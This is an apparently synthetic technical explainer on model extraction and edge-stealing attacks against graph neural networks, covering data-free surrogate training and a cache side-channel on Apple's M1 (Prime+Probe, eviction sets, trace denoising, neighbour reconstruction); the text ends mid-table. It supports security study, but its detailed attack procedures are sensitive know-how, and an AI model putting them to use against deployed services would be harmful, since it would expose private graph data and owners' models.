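# Stealing the edges and the behaviour of graph neural networks through side channels and data-free extraction

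## What a graph neural network holds that can be stolen

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a social network, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships; in a bank's records, the nodes might be accounts and the edges payments. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that computes a prediction for a node from the features of that node and its neighbours, the nodes it shares an edge with. Companies use GNNs to recommend products and to predict the properties of molecules. Cloud providers also offer trained GNNs through public query interfaces (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, *GraphIP-Bench*, 2026), so a customer can get predictions without seeing the model.

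Whoever runs such a service could lose the graph's edges and the trained model. The edges may be private, since they can show who knows whom or who paid whom. The trained model is expensive, and a copy would save a thief the fee. Someone with a stolen fraud detector could also search it for transactions that it lets through. In *SLAC*, Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026) recovered edges on an Apple M1 computer through a side channel, which is information that leaks from how a computation runs rather than from its output. They used an ordinary program on the same machine to work out which memory the graphics processor had read. In *Unveiling the Secrets without Data*, Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained a copy of a GNN on its outputs for invented graphs, using none of the owner's data. The deployed GNN under attack is called the victim model, and the attacker's copy is called the surrogate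 model.

### One layer, worked by hand

Each node has a list of numbers called its features. If a node represents a scientific paper, its features might record which words occur in the paper. Stacking these lists gives a matrix H with one row per node. The edges are stored separately in the adjacency matrix A, which has a row and a column for every node. An entry is 1 if an edge joins the two nodes and 0 otherwise.

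Most GNNs work by message passing, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Privacy in Graph Neural Networks*, split into two steps. AGGREGATE combines the neighbours' current numbers into one list, and UPDATE merges that list with the node's own. The graph convolutional network (GCN) that Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, proposed does both in one line:

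H′ = σ(ÂHW)

Kipf and Welling compute Â from the adjacency matrix by putting a 1 on the diagonal, so that each node counts as its own neighbour, and then dividing each entry by the square root of the product of the two nodes' neighbour counts. W contains the weights learned during training. σ is a non-linear function, typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

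In a small example, four nodes form a ring with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1. Each node has three neighbours, counting itself, so every non-zero entry of Â is 1/√(3 × 3) = 1/3, and multiplying by Â averages a node's features with those of its two neighbours. Each node has two features, and W has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first output is therefore the first feature minus the second, and the second output is the second feature minus the first. The node's label is "red" if the first output is larger and "blue" otherwise.

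| Node | Features | Neighbours | Average (ÂH) | Times W | After ReLU | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 2, 4 | (1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (0, 2) | blue |
| 2 | (0, 3) | 1, 3 | (3, 1) | (2, −2) | (2, 0) | red |
| 3 | (6, 0) | 2, 4 | (2, 3) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | blue |
| 4 | (0, 6) | 1, 3 | (3, 2) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | red |

Node 1 would be red on its own features. Its neighbours make it blue.

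If we now replace edges 2–3 and 4–1 with 2–4 and 1–3, keeping the features and weights fixed, the graph is still a ring, but node 1 averages with nodes 2 and 3. The four outputs become (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every label flips. If we instead keep the original edges and reverse the sign of every weight, we get the same four outputs. So the edges (in Â) and the weights (in W) are separate secrets, and somebody who sees only these outputs cannot tell which of the two has changed. Training fits W to a particular graph, so the two are related in a real model, but knowing one does not reveal the other.

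A practical GCN stacks several such layers, usually two. Each added layer brings in nodes one step further away, so with two layers a prediction about a node also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. To make that prediction, the computer has to fetch the features of these other nodes, and the private edges determine which nodes it fetches.

An owner could protect the edges by leaving them out, but the model would be less accurate. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) compared GNNs with two models that ignore edges, averaging over 100 random divisions of each dataset. On Cora, a graph of papers and citations, the GCN labelled 81.5% of test nodes correctly, and the better of the two models without edges labelled 58.2%. On Computers, a graph of Amazon products, the figures were 82.6% and 64.1%. The gap was smaller on Pubmed, another citation graph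 (77.8% against 70.0%).

### What the model predicts, and for which nodes

In node classification, the model gives each node a label, such as the subject of a paper. In graph classification, it labels whole graphs, such as molecules. In link prediction, it takes two nodes and estimates whether an edge joins them. A link predictor may predict an edge between two nodes that have none in the stored graph, so selling link predictions is not the same as publishing the adjacency matrix.

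Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) distinguished transductive from inductive models in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*. A transductive model makes predictions only for the nodes of one fixed graph, all of which are present during training. An inductive model can handle nodes or entire graphs that were absent from training. Kipf and Welling designed the GCN for the transductive setting. Hamilton and colleagues derived an inductive variant of it and proposed GraphSAGE, which learns how to combine neighbours' features and uses a fixed-size random sample of neighbours, whereas the GCN uses all of them.

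What an attacker can steal depends on who supplies the graph. If the service stores the graph and the customer only names a node, every query makes the machine read that node's private neighbours. If the customer supplies the graph, the machine reads the customer's edges instead, and an attacker spying on its memory would learn only what they had just submitted. That query still runs through the weights W, though, which is all someone copying the model needs.

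### Edges, weights and behaviour

Three different things go by the name of theft in this literature.

An attacker may want the edges, which are recorded in the adjacency matrix, and may try to recover some or all of them. Zhang and colleagues call this graph structure reconstruction and list it separately from model theft. The attacker succeeds by obtaining a correct list of edges and doesn't need to learn anything about W.

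An attacker may also want the exact weights. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains that queries alone cannot recover them from networks that use ReLU, because many different sets of weights produce identical outputs. The same applies to GCNs. In a two-layer GCN, multiplying every weight that leads into one hidden unit by ten and dividing every weight that leads out of it by ten leaves all predictions unchanged. Queries can at best produce a functionally equivalent model, one that agrees with the victim on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues achieved this for ordinary (non-graph) networks with a single hidden layer, assuming the attacker sees the model's raw scores to 64-bit precision. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) reports recovered networks whose outputs stay within 2⁻⁴⁵ of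 the original's on all but about one input in a billion, and notes that one method of bounding the error exactly works only for small networks. An attacker with physical access can sometimes recover the weights themselves. Jagielski and colleagues cite an attack by Batina and others that did so from the power consumption of the chip running the network.

Most attackers train a surrogate rather than recover the victim's exact weights. They submit inputs to the victim, record its outputs, and train their own model on the pairs. *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) at one point describes the goal as reconstructing the weights W. This is misleading, because the paper goes on to count an attack as successful when the copy performs similarly, even if its weights or architecture differ.

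Data-free extraction trains a surrogate model on synthetic queries, without any of the victim's training data. The surrogate behaves like the victim, but it does not give the attacker the victim's weights or the owner's graph. Zhuang and colleagues use a two-layer GCN as the default surrogate even when the victim has a different architecture, so the two models' weights often cannot be compared one by one.

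There is also a limit to how closely a trained copy can match its original. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on a classifier for small images of clothing. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), and even an attacker with the victim's exact training set got copies that agreed with it on only about 93.4% of test images. Using the victim's random seeds as well raised this to only 93.7%. On random noise, agreement fell to roughly 60%. The percentages may differ for GNNs, but a finding that two models behave alike applies only to the kind of input tested.

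### What to ask of every attacker

Two attacks with the same success rate can require very different things of the attacker. Five questions cover most of these differences.

1. Where does the attacker's code run? A paying customer on the other side of a network has no view of the server's cache. The attacker of Xu and colleagues needs a program running on the same machine as the GNN, although that program requires no special privileges.
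2. What may the attacker submit? It could be the name of a node in a stored graph, or a whole graph with features and edges of the attacker's choosing.
3. What comes back? Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels: the predicted class alone, the class with its confidence score, the scores of the few likeliest classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw numbers from which the model computes those scores. An answer with only the predicted class is a hard label, and it gives a copyist the least to work with.
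4. What data does the attacker already hold? Wu and colleagues consider node features, edges and a "shadow graph" (a different graph from the same domain), and build seven attacks from the combinations. The one combination they leave out, where the attacker has none of the three, is the data-free case. Zhao and colleagues use a simpler division into features only, edges only, both, and data free.
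5. How many queries may the attacker make? Zhao and colleagues give every attack the same number at each of five budget levels. Elsewhere the counts are treacherous, since one query can mean one node or an invented graph with many nodes, and then a hundred queries may bring in thousands of labels.

An attack can require little in one respect and a lot in another. Zhuang and colleagues' attacker has no data and receives only hard labels, but must be able to submit entire graphs. Xu and colleagues' attacker doesn't need the model's outputs, since the edges come from the cache, but must first get a program onto the victim's computer.

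### Measuring success

Precision and recall are the usual measures of how well an attack steals edges. Suppose a graph has 10 edges and an attacker reports 12, of which 9 are real. Precision is the share of reported edges that are real, 9/12 or 75%. Recall is the share of real edges that the attacker reported, 9/10 or 90%. An attacker can get perfect recall by reporting every possible pair of nodes, and might get perfect precision by reporting only one safe guess. F1 combines the two measures and is high only when both are high. It is twice their product divided by their sum, which here is 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90), or about 82%.

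Accuracy over all pairs of nodes would be a poor measure of an edge-stealing attack. The Cora graph has 2,708 nodes, and so about 3.67 million possible pairs, but only some 5,300 edges. An attacker who reported no edges would be right about 99.86% of the pairs.

The measures for surrogates are accuracy, the share of test nodes that the surrogate labels correctly, and fidelity, the share on which surrogate and victim give the same label. A more accurate surrogate can have lower fidelity. If the victim labels 80 of 100 test nodes correctly, a surrogate that repeats all 20 of its mistakes and adds 10 of its own has 70% accuracy and 90% fidelity. A surrogate that labels all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy but only 80% fidelity.

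The number of classes also affects how often a surrogate agrees with its victim. A surrogate that guessed at random would agree a third of the time with three classes and 2.5% of the time with forty.

### The graphs that researchers attack

Most of these experiments use the same few public datasets. In Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and OGB-Arxiv, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. In Computers and Photo, which Shchur and colleagues introduced, the nodes are Amazon products and an edge connects two products that customers often buy together.

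| Graph | Edges stand for | Features per node | Classes | Nodes | Edges, counted once | Edges, counted in both directions | Nodes / edges in the version of Zhuang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | citations | 1,433 | 7 | 2,708 | 5,429 | 10,556 | 2,485 / 5,069 |
| Citeseer | citations | 3,703 | 6 | 3,327 | 4,732 | 9,104 | not used |
| Pubmed | citations | 500 | 3 | 19,717 | 44,338 | 88,648 | 19,717 / 44,324 |
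| Computers | joint purchases | 767 | 10 | 13,752 | 245,861 | 491,722 | 13,381 / 245,778 |
| Photo | joint purchases | 745 | 8 | 7,650 | 119,081 | 238,162 | not used |
| OGB-Arxiv | citations | 128 | 40 | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | not used | 169,343 / 1,166,243 |

The counts disagree because researchers count differently. Xu and colleagues list 491,722 edges for Computers, exactly twice the number in the survey *Graph Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), so they count each edge twice, once from each end. Double counting doubles the absolute number of edges recovered but doesn't change the percentage, provided the stolen edges are counted the same way. Zhuang and colleagues count each edge once and have fewer nodes in Cora and Computers, presumably because they follow the data splits of Shchur and colleagues, who keep only the largest connected component (the largest set of nodes in which every node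 can be reached from every other along edges). Kipf and Welling's 5,429 edges for Cora are slightly more than half of 10,556, perhaps because later copies of the dataset drop duplicate links.

The five smaller graphs vary more in density than in size. Nodes have about 36 neighbours on average in Computers and about 31 in Photo, but between three and five in Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Disentangling many neighbours at once is harder for an attacker than finding three.

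None of these edges is secret; the experimenters simulate a private graph by withholding them from their own attacks. Hu, Fey and colleagues (2020), in *Open Graph Benchmark*, the collection that includes OGB-Arxiv, criticise the older graphs as far smaller than those in real applications, which have more than a million nodes. They cite a finding that the features reveal information about the label for 42% of Cora's nodes and 62% of Citeseer's. They also observe that different GNNs score almost identically on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. This last point matters for measuring fidelity. Two models trained separately on Cora would probably agree on a large share of its nodes, so a surrogate's fidelity there means little unless it is compared with that of a similar model that never saw the victim's outputs.

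## How a shared cache shows which memory the GPU has read

Hardware attacks on GNNs are recent, but researchers have been extracting secrets from chips running other neural networks since at least 2018. They have measured power consumption, electromagnetic emission, timing and cache use, and the secrets they recovered have tended to depend on what they measured.

### What leaks from other neural networks

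To recover weights, attackers usually measure a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the product to a running total, and the power the chip draws at each step depends slightly on the numbers involved. *Double Strike* (2026) describes an attacker who knows the inputs and works through the weights in order. For each weight, the attacker tries every candidate value, computes the running total it would produce, and predicts the power draw from that total, for instance by counting the 1s in its binary form. The candidate whose predictions best match the measurements is probably the real weight.

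*CSI Neural Network* (2018) reports recovering weights, activation functions and the numbers of layers and neurons from networks on two kinds of microcontroller. *BarraCUDA* (2023) extended weight recovery to Nvidia's Jetson graphics processors, which are noisier targets because they run many threads at once. *Guess My Weight* (2026) uses power measurements to recover a weight stored in single precision, the 32-bit format common in neural networks. According to the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), the Hermes attack produced a network with the same architecture, training settings and weights as the original.

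Cache attacks on neural networks have mostly recovered their architectures. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes two attacks, Deep Cache and Cache Telepathy, that reconstructed the structure of image-recognition networks by probing the cache for traces of shared library code. A third attack, Leaky DNN, inferred layer dimensions from delays when a GPU switches between users.

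Timing can also expose private data. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) exploited a delay in Intel's matrix-multiplication unit, which powers down when idle and takes longer to respond afterwards. By timing their own instructions on the same processor core, they could tell with 81% accuracy whether a given input had been in a language-type model's training data. In *FEATUREBLEED*, Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026) attacked without sharing a machine with the victim. Some chips skip multiplications by zero, so the response time depends on the data, including private records that the service looks up itself. On an Nvidia A100, they inferred with 70.3% accuracy which of ten surgical procedures a patient had undergone.

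No published attack appears to have recovered a GNN's weights from hardware leakage. One seems possible, since multiplying by W involves the same multiplications and running totals that the power attack targets. But that attack requires known inputs, and in a GCN the numbers multiplied by the weights may already be averages over private neighbours, so an attacker might need to recover the edges first.

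The edges are what Xu and colleagues set out to recover.

### Caches and Prime+Probe

A cache is a small memory that keeps copies of recently used data. Reading from it is faster than reading from main memory, and a program can time its own reads. *EXAM* (Xu, Ding and Fei, 2025), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, measured about 220 ticks for a read from the M1's shared cache and about 430 for a read from main memory. Its clock was an ordinary thread that counted continuously, so it required no special privileges.

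Data enters the cache in blocks called lines, which are 128 bytes long on the M1. The cache consists of sets, each with room for a fixed number of lines, and a line's address in memory determines which set it goes into. Once a set is full, a new line can enter only by replacing, or evicting, an old one.

Prime+Probe turns evictions into a signal. The attacker can't read the victim's memory, but lines from both programs compete for space in the same sets. Suppose that a set holds four lines:

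1. The attacker primes the set by filling it with four lines of their own.
2. The victim runs. If it reads data that belongs in this set, its line evicts one of the attacker's.
3. The attacker probes the set by reading the four lines again and timing each read. Three fast reads and one slow one mean that something else has used the set. Four fast reads mean that nothing has.

A slow read reveals the cache set but not the address. On an M1 with 8 GB of memory, 16,384 lines map to each set, so the attacker learns little from one eviction. However, a node's features usually occupy many lines, and the attacker can try to recognise the node from the pattern of sets those lines fall into.

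The attacks in *EXAM* were coarser because they measured how much of the whole shared cache other programs had used, without distinguishing one set from another. On the M1, when attacker and victim used the same browser, the attacks could tell about 90% of the time which of 100 websites a user was loading. The same measurements would not show which nodes a GNN had read, because two nodes with equally long feature lists take up about the same amount of cache.

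### What the GPU leaves behind on the M1

The M1 combines a CPU and a GPU on one chip, and both use the same main memory. Its four fast CPU cores share a 12 MB L2 cache, and its four slower cores share a separate one. All eight cores and the GPU share the system-level cache (SLC). The SLC has 4,096 sets of 16 lines, so it holds 65,536 lines, or 8 MB.

The CPU and the GPU fill the SLC differently. When the CPU reads from main memory, the line goes into the L2 and moves to the SLC only when the L2 needs the space. The SLC is therefore exclusive of the CPU's caches, so a line of CPU data is never in both. When the GPU reads data that the CPU's caches don't hold, the line goes straight into the SLC, where it can evict a line that the attacker placed earlier. If the SLC also excluded lines held by the GPU, the attacker might be unable to detect the victim's reads.

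The exclusion on the CPU side hinders the attacker, because a program that simply reads its own data fills the L2 and may leave the SLC untouched. Xu and colleagues also found that if a line was already in the L2, the GPU took it directly from there, and no copy entered the SLC. Once the CPU had read a line from the SLC, later reads of that line came from the CPU's own caches, so the attacker gets one useful timing per line before having to prime again.

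The first complication may sometimes protect the victim. If a node's features were in the CPU's caches when the GPU read them, the read would presumably leave no new line in the SLC, and the attacker would miss it.

### Working out which addresses share a set

To fill a chosen cache set, an attacker needs an eviction set, which is a group of addresses that all map to that cache set. The usual method starts with a large pool of addresses and discards those not needed to fill the cache set. On many processors, some address bits give part of the set number, which keeps the pool to a few thousand lines. On the M1's SLC, the pool contains tens of thousands, and Xu and colleagues found that noise made this pruning unreliable.

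They compared patterns of evictions instead. They used the GPU to fill the SLC with a large block of filler lines, had it read a single test line, and then checked from the CPU which filler lines the cache had evicted. They call this list the test line's collision profile. Test lines in the same set compete with the same fillers, so their profiles are similar. Grouping the test lines by similarity produced 4,096 clusters, one for each set. A single wrong timing matters less than in pruning because each decision uses many observations.

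They then used the clusters to work out how the chip computes a set number. Numbering 4,096 sets takes 12 bits. On their 8 GB machine, an address has 33 bits, of which the lowest seven only give the position inside a 128-byte line. That leaves 26 bits that could affect the set number. They assumed that each bit of the set number is the XOR of some of these 26 bits, which is 1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. There are 2²⁶ such formulas, about 67 million. A correct one must give the same result for every address in a cluster, and give 0 for half the clusters and 1 for the other half.

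This test left 4,095 formulas, which is the expected number because 12 independent XOR formulas can be combined in exactly 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 ways. Any 12 independent formulas from the list identify the sets correctly, although the set numbers may differ from those the hardware uses internally.

Xu and colleagues obtained the physical addresses for this analysis through a macOS programming interface. An ordinary program doesn't have access to physical addresses, so the attack builds its eviction sets from timing alone, and the formulas only check them.

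Some of these findings conflict with the earlier study, *EXAM*. It concluded that the lowest 13 address bits have no effect on the set, which would put up to 64 consecutive lines into the same set. The formulas in *SLAC* use some of those bits, and so spread consecutive lines across sets. The edge attack relies on this spread because it recognises a node by the sets its features occupy. The studies also disagree about evictions. *EXAM* found that the SLC chooses the line to replace more or less at random, while *SLAC* found that it replaces the least recently used one. If the choice were random, a line read by the victim would sometimes evict another of the victim's lines instead of one of the attacker's, and the attacker's count would be too low. Xu and colleagues don't explain either difference, but the low rate of undercounting they measured seems to fit their own account of evictions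 better.

### Priming from the CPU or from the GPU

An attacker who wants to watch the whole SLC has to fill all 65,536 places in it. Xu and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

In the CPU method, the attacker reads 65,536 lines chosen to fill the SLC. These lines enter the L2 first, and as its sets fill up, the older ones spill into the SLC. The most recent ones are still in the L2, so the attacker reads a second group of lines that belong to the same L2 sets and push out the remaining lines from the first group.

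Xu and colleagues put most of their design effort into shrinking that second group. The L2 has 8,192 sets of 12 lines, so if the first group used every set, the second would need about 98,000 lines. They restricted the first group to addresses in which four particular bits are zero, which confined it to 512 L2 sets, so 6,144 lines are enough to push it out. The restriction takes more memory, because only eight lines in each 16 KB page are usable and the first group spreads over 8,192 pages. When they fixed a fifth bit, the number of pages doubled and macOS often moved pages during the attack, which ruined the eviction sets. With four bits fixed, priming takes about 7 milliseconds.

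The paper seems inconsistent here. According to a later passage, six bits of the SLC's set number each come directly from a single address bit, and the range of address bits given includes the four that the attacker holds at zero. Taken literally, this would mean the CPU method could not reach fifteen-sixteenths of the SLC's sets. The passage is probably a loose description of formulas that combine one of these low bits with several higher ones, since the attacker could then still reach every set by varying the higher bits.

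An attacker who can also run code on the GPU can prime in about 0.7 milliseconds. GPU reads enter the SLC directly, so the attacker doesn't need the second group, and 65,536 threads each handle one line. The CPU may still hold copies of the lines from the last probe, and the GPU would then fetch them from there and leave the SLC unfilled, so the attacker runs two GPU programs in succession. The first writes to every line, which invalidates the CPU's copies, and the second reads every line, which brings it into the SLC. The reads are necessary because GPU writes on the M1 don't place lines in the SLC.

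In both versions, the attacker probes the cache from the CPU, because Apple's GPUs have no reliable fine-grained clock. The attacker times reads of all 65,536 lines, which takes about 5 milliseconds, and counts the slow reads in each set. This gives 4,096 counts between 0 and 16. Each count shows how many lines the victim brought into that set, which is more informative than a yes or no.

Xu and colleagues present the CPU version as requiring no GPU access, which is true of its priming and probing but not of the preparation they describe. They build the eviction set for the SLC by comparing collision profiles, using the GPU both to fill the cache and to read the test lines. An attacker couldn't easily do this in advance on another computer, because the physical addresses behind a program's memory differ from one machine to the next. It may be possible to prepare the eviction sets from the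 CPU alone, but the paper doesn't describe a way to do so. The attack is therefore less firmly established for someone who has only an ordinary CPU program than for someone who can also use the GPU.

### How much the channel can carry

Before attacking real programs, Xu and colleagues tested the cache as a covert channel, in which two programs cooperate to pass a message through hardware not meant to carry one. The test measures how much information can get through under good conditions. A side-channel attack is harder because the victim program isn't written to send anything.

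In their test, a GPU program sent bits to a CPU program. It filled all 16 places in an agreed cache set to send a 1 and left the set alone to send a 0. The receiver then timed its access to the last five lines it had primed. If the cache replaces the oldest lines first, light background activity will leave those five lines in place, but the sender will remove them when it fills the set.

With GPU priming, the receiver read more than 99% of bits correctly using one cache set per bit, so each round carried 4,096 bits. With CPU priming, it read only 88% correctly. Using four sets per bit raised accuracy above 99% again but reduced each round to 1,024 bits. The resulting rates were 400 kilobits per second with GPU priming and 62.5 with CPU priming, which imply rounds of roughly 10 and 16 milliseconds. The priming step itself is ten times faster on the GPU. The paper's introduction describes GPU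 priming as 6.4 times faster, but that figure is the ratio between the two transmission rates.

### Removing the noise

A GNN that reads a neighbour's features might bring only one or two lines into a given set, far fewer than the covert sender's 16. Other activity easily hides a signal this small. Xu and colleagues found that background work, such as updating the display, evicted one to four lines per set even when no victim was running.

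Much of this activity is the same from run to run, so the attacker subtracts it. They take one measurement while the GPU runs the victim's library function with an empty list of nodes, and another while it runs the real query. The cache lines that differ should be the ones that hold the neighbours' features. The paper doesn't explain how an attacker without GPU access would arrange the empty run.

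Subtraction doesn't remove noise that varies over time, so for the GNN attack, Xu and colleagues average the counts over 4,000 runs of the same query with CPU priming, or 1,000 with GPU priming. The averages cluster around 0, 1 and 2 lines per set, and the attacker rounds them to these values, with cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5.

They also tried grouping the 4,096 sets into 64 blocks of 64 and recording only whether the victim had used each block. This needs only a single run, and it works when each item in memory fills a regular, evenly aligned stretch of sets, as in the word tables of language models. The paper uses this grouping to recover words from prompts and responses. Node features aren't laid out as regularly, so the GNN attack needs the repeated runs.

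| | CPU priming | GPU priming |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prime | about 7 ms | about 0.7 ms |
| Time to probe, from the CPU | about 5 ms | about 5 ms |
| Covert-channel rate | 62.5 Kbps | 400 Kbps |
| Averaging: number of runs | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Averaging: sets with too low a count | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Averaging: sets with too high a count | 0.53% | 0.37% |
| Grouping, one run: used blocks missed | 0.17% | 0.08% |
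| Grouping, one run: unused blocks reported as used | 2.63% | 1.03% |

With CPU priming, about 22 of the 4,096 sets (0.53%) have too high a count, and one or two (0.04%) have too low a count. An attacker is therefore more likely to see false activity than to miss real activity.

Reaching these error rates takes time. Four thousand rounds of priming and probing from the CPU take about 48 seconds, not counting the victim's own computation or the empty runs used for subtraction. A thousand rounds with GPU priming take about six seconds. The attacker must also make the victim repeat the same query thousands of times, priming the cache before each run and probing it afterwards. This is possible with a GNN that answers queries on request, but not with a program that reads its private data once and stops.

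Heavy use of the computer might defeat the averaging. In *EXAM*, static web pages and light applications barely affected the coarser measurements, but video calls and video playback overwhelmed them. Xu and colleagues do not report testing the finer channel with such programs running.

### Other Apple chips, and Apple's response

All the measurements in *SLAC* come from the M1, which Apple released in 2020. Xu and colleagues expect both versions of the attack to work on the M1 Pro, M1 Max and M2 once an attacker has recalculated the set formulas, because those chips share the same general design, but they didn't test this. They are less confident about the M3. Its GPU manages memory in a new way that Apple calls Dynamic Caching, which could change how data moves between the GPU and the SLC.

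*EXAM* also ran its coarse attacks on a newer chip, the M3 Pro, and told black pixels from white ones with 94% accuracy by measuring how much of the SLC the GPU had used. GPU activity therefore still affects the shared cache on that chip, but this doesn't establish that an attacker could track that activity set by set.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Charting the Cache Side-Channel Frontier*, studied the M4 and found several new obstacles, including an extra buffer that obscures timing differences and a prefetcher (a circuit that loads data before a program requests it) that disrupts the order of evictions. Their attempts to build eviction sets for the SLC still succeeded 90% of the time, which removes one of the main doubts about newer chips. However, their result concerns attacks between groups of CPU cores, and nobody seems to have shown on an M4 that a GNN's reads on the GPU are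 visible at the same resolution.

It is unclear whether Apple knew of *SLAC* before publication. In the paper's ethics statement, Xu and colleagues say that they experimented only on their own computers and plan to release their tools publicly, but they don't mention notifying Apple, and no response from the company has come to light. Other companies have responded to similar findings. After Kalyanapu and colleagues reported their attack to Intel, the computer maker Lenovo released a firmware update against its most serious variants. Intel and Nvidia confirmed Asher and colleagues' findings but said that they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, because the leak comes from optimisations that make their chips fast. They recommended that customers defend themselves in software.

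## Reconstructing a graph from cache traces

The cache channel gives the attacker 4,096 counts, one for each set of the M1's system-level cache (SLC). Xu and colleagues turn these counts into a graph by querying one node at a time, working out which nodes' features the GPU has read, and recording an edge from the queried node to each of those nodes.

The leak comes from a single function, `index_select`, in PyTorch, the library that runs the GNN. PyTorch keeps the feature lists of all nodes in memory that the CPU and GPU share. When a query is made for a node, the model calls `index_select` to copy the neighbours' feature lists into a temporary table for the layer to combine. The GPU has to read each list to copy it, which leaves lines in the SLC. A feature list in Cora has 1,433 numbers and occupies about 47 cache lines. The cache sets that hold these lines are the node's footprint.

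### From a trace to a list of neighbours

The attacker starts by building a table M with a row for every node and a column for every cache set. An entry is 1 if the node's features occupy that set and 0 if they don't. The attacker has to measure the entries because macOS hides the physical addresses needed to calculate them.

The attacker then queries a node, records a trace, and removes noise by subtraction and averaging to get v. The GPU reads all the neighbours in one batch, so v is the sum of their footprints. The attacker then has to work out which rows of M add up to v.

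Here is a small example with six cache sets and four nodes.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | Set 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Node b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Node c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Node d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trace v | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The attacker first discards every node whose footprint exceeds v in any set. This rules out node d, which occupies a line in each of sets 3 and 5, where v has none. Nodes a, b and c remain. The trace contains four lines and each node occupies two, so the queried node should have two neighbours, and the attacker tries every pair. The footprints of a and b add up to exactly v. The pair a and c would put two lines into set 1, where v has only one, and b and c would do the same in set 2. The neighbours are therefore a and b.

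Xu and colleagues call this a set-cover problem, which means finding the smallest collection of footprints that accounts for the whole trace. The procedure in their appendix is slightly looser because it accepts any group of the estimated size whose summed footprint stays within v, even if some lines in v remain unexplained. This suits a noisy trace, since the channel shows false activity far more often than it misses real activity.

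The paper gives two different rules for cases where several groups pass. In the main text, the attacker keeps only the nodes common to all the groups, while in the appendix the attacker keeps every node that appears in at least one of them. If a+b and a+c both passed, the main text's rule would return only a, and the appendix's rule would return a, b and c. The experiments probably used the appendix's rule, because it loses fewer real neighbours and better fits the high recall in the results.

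### When the attacker skips the pruning

To prune, the attacker needs to know how many neighbours to look for. They estimate this number, m̂, by dividing the total of v by f̄, the average number of lines per node. If the estimate is off by one, the attacker tests groups of the wrong size and may throw out real neighbours.

The estimate has two sources of error. Feature lists can start partway through a cache line, so some nodes occupy one line more than others. If a share p of nodes has the extra line, the total for m neighbours varies with a standard deviation of √(m·p(1 − p)). Measurement noise adds an error proportional to the total, and Xu and colleagues put the proportion η at 0.6% with CPU priming and 0.4% with GPU priming. They trust the estimate as long as

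1.96 · √(m·p(1 − p)) / f̄ + η·m < 0.5

The factor 1.96 gives 95% confidence, and m̂ rounds to the right whole number if its error is below 0.5. The threshold T is the largest m that satisfies the inequality. For Cora, f̄ is 46.78 and p is 0.78, so with CPU priming the left side is 0.494 at 60 neighbours and just over 0.5 at 61. T is therefore 60, which matches the paper. For Computers with CPU priming, however, the same formula gives 65, and the paper lists 53. Xu and colleagues call their thresholds calibrated, so they may have adjusted some of them.

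The attacker returns the whole candidate list unpruned if m̂ reaches T, if the list has at most m̂ entries, if no group passes the test, or if there are more than 100,000 groups to try.

On dense graphs, the cap on groups seems to matter more than T. An average node in Computers has 36 neighbours, well below the T of 53. If its candidate list contains 40 nodes, there are 91,390 ways to choose 36 of them, which is just within the cap, but a 41st candidate raises the number to 749,398 and the attacker has to skip the pruning. Pruning can therefore help for such a node only if the list contains at most four false candidates. GPU priming raises T for Computers from 53 to 93 but barely improves precision at this stage (from 30.8% to 33.2%), as one would expect if T were rarely the obstacle.

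### Checking each edge from both ends

The attacker removes many of the remaining errors by querying every node and comparing the neighbour lists. The graphs are undirected, so if u is a neighbour of v, then v is a neighbour of u. The attacker keeps an edge only if each node appears in the other's list.

Suppose the node queried in the example was e, e's own footprint is sets 3 and 6, and the attacker had to skip the pruning. The list for e then contains a, b and c, although c is not a neighbour. When the attacker queries a and b, both traces have lines in sets 3 and 6, so e appears in both lists. The only neighbour of c is d, so the trace for c has lines in sets 3 and 5. It has no line in set 6, so e isn't in c's list, and the attacker deletes the false edge between e and c.

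The check lowers recall, because the attacker has to find each real edge twice. On Cora with CPU priming, recall from single queries was 97.2%. After the check, Xu and colleagues measured 94.2%, close to the 94.5% (0.972²) expected if misses at the two ends were independent.

They ran the attack on a GCN with five datasets. Each cell below gives precision / recall in per cent.

| Graph | Neighbours per node | Lines per node | CPU priming, before check | CPU priming, after check | GPU priming, before check | GPU priming, after check |
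|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3.9 | 47 | 84.3 / 97.2 | 98.2 / 94.2 | 90.6 / 98.8 | 99.9 / 97.3 |
| Citeseer | 2.7 | 118 | 91.6 / 94.2 | 97.8 / 90.5 | 95.2 / 97.3 | 99.2 / 94.1 |
| Pubmed | 4.5 | 18 | 82.9 / 99.1 | 99.8 / 97.9 | 83.2 / 99.6 | 99.9 / 98.8 |
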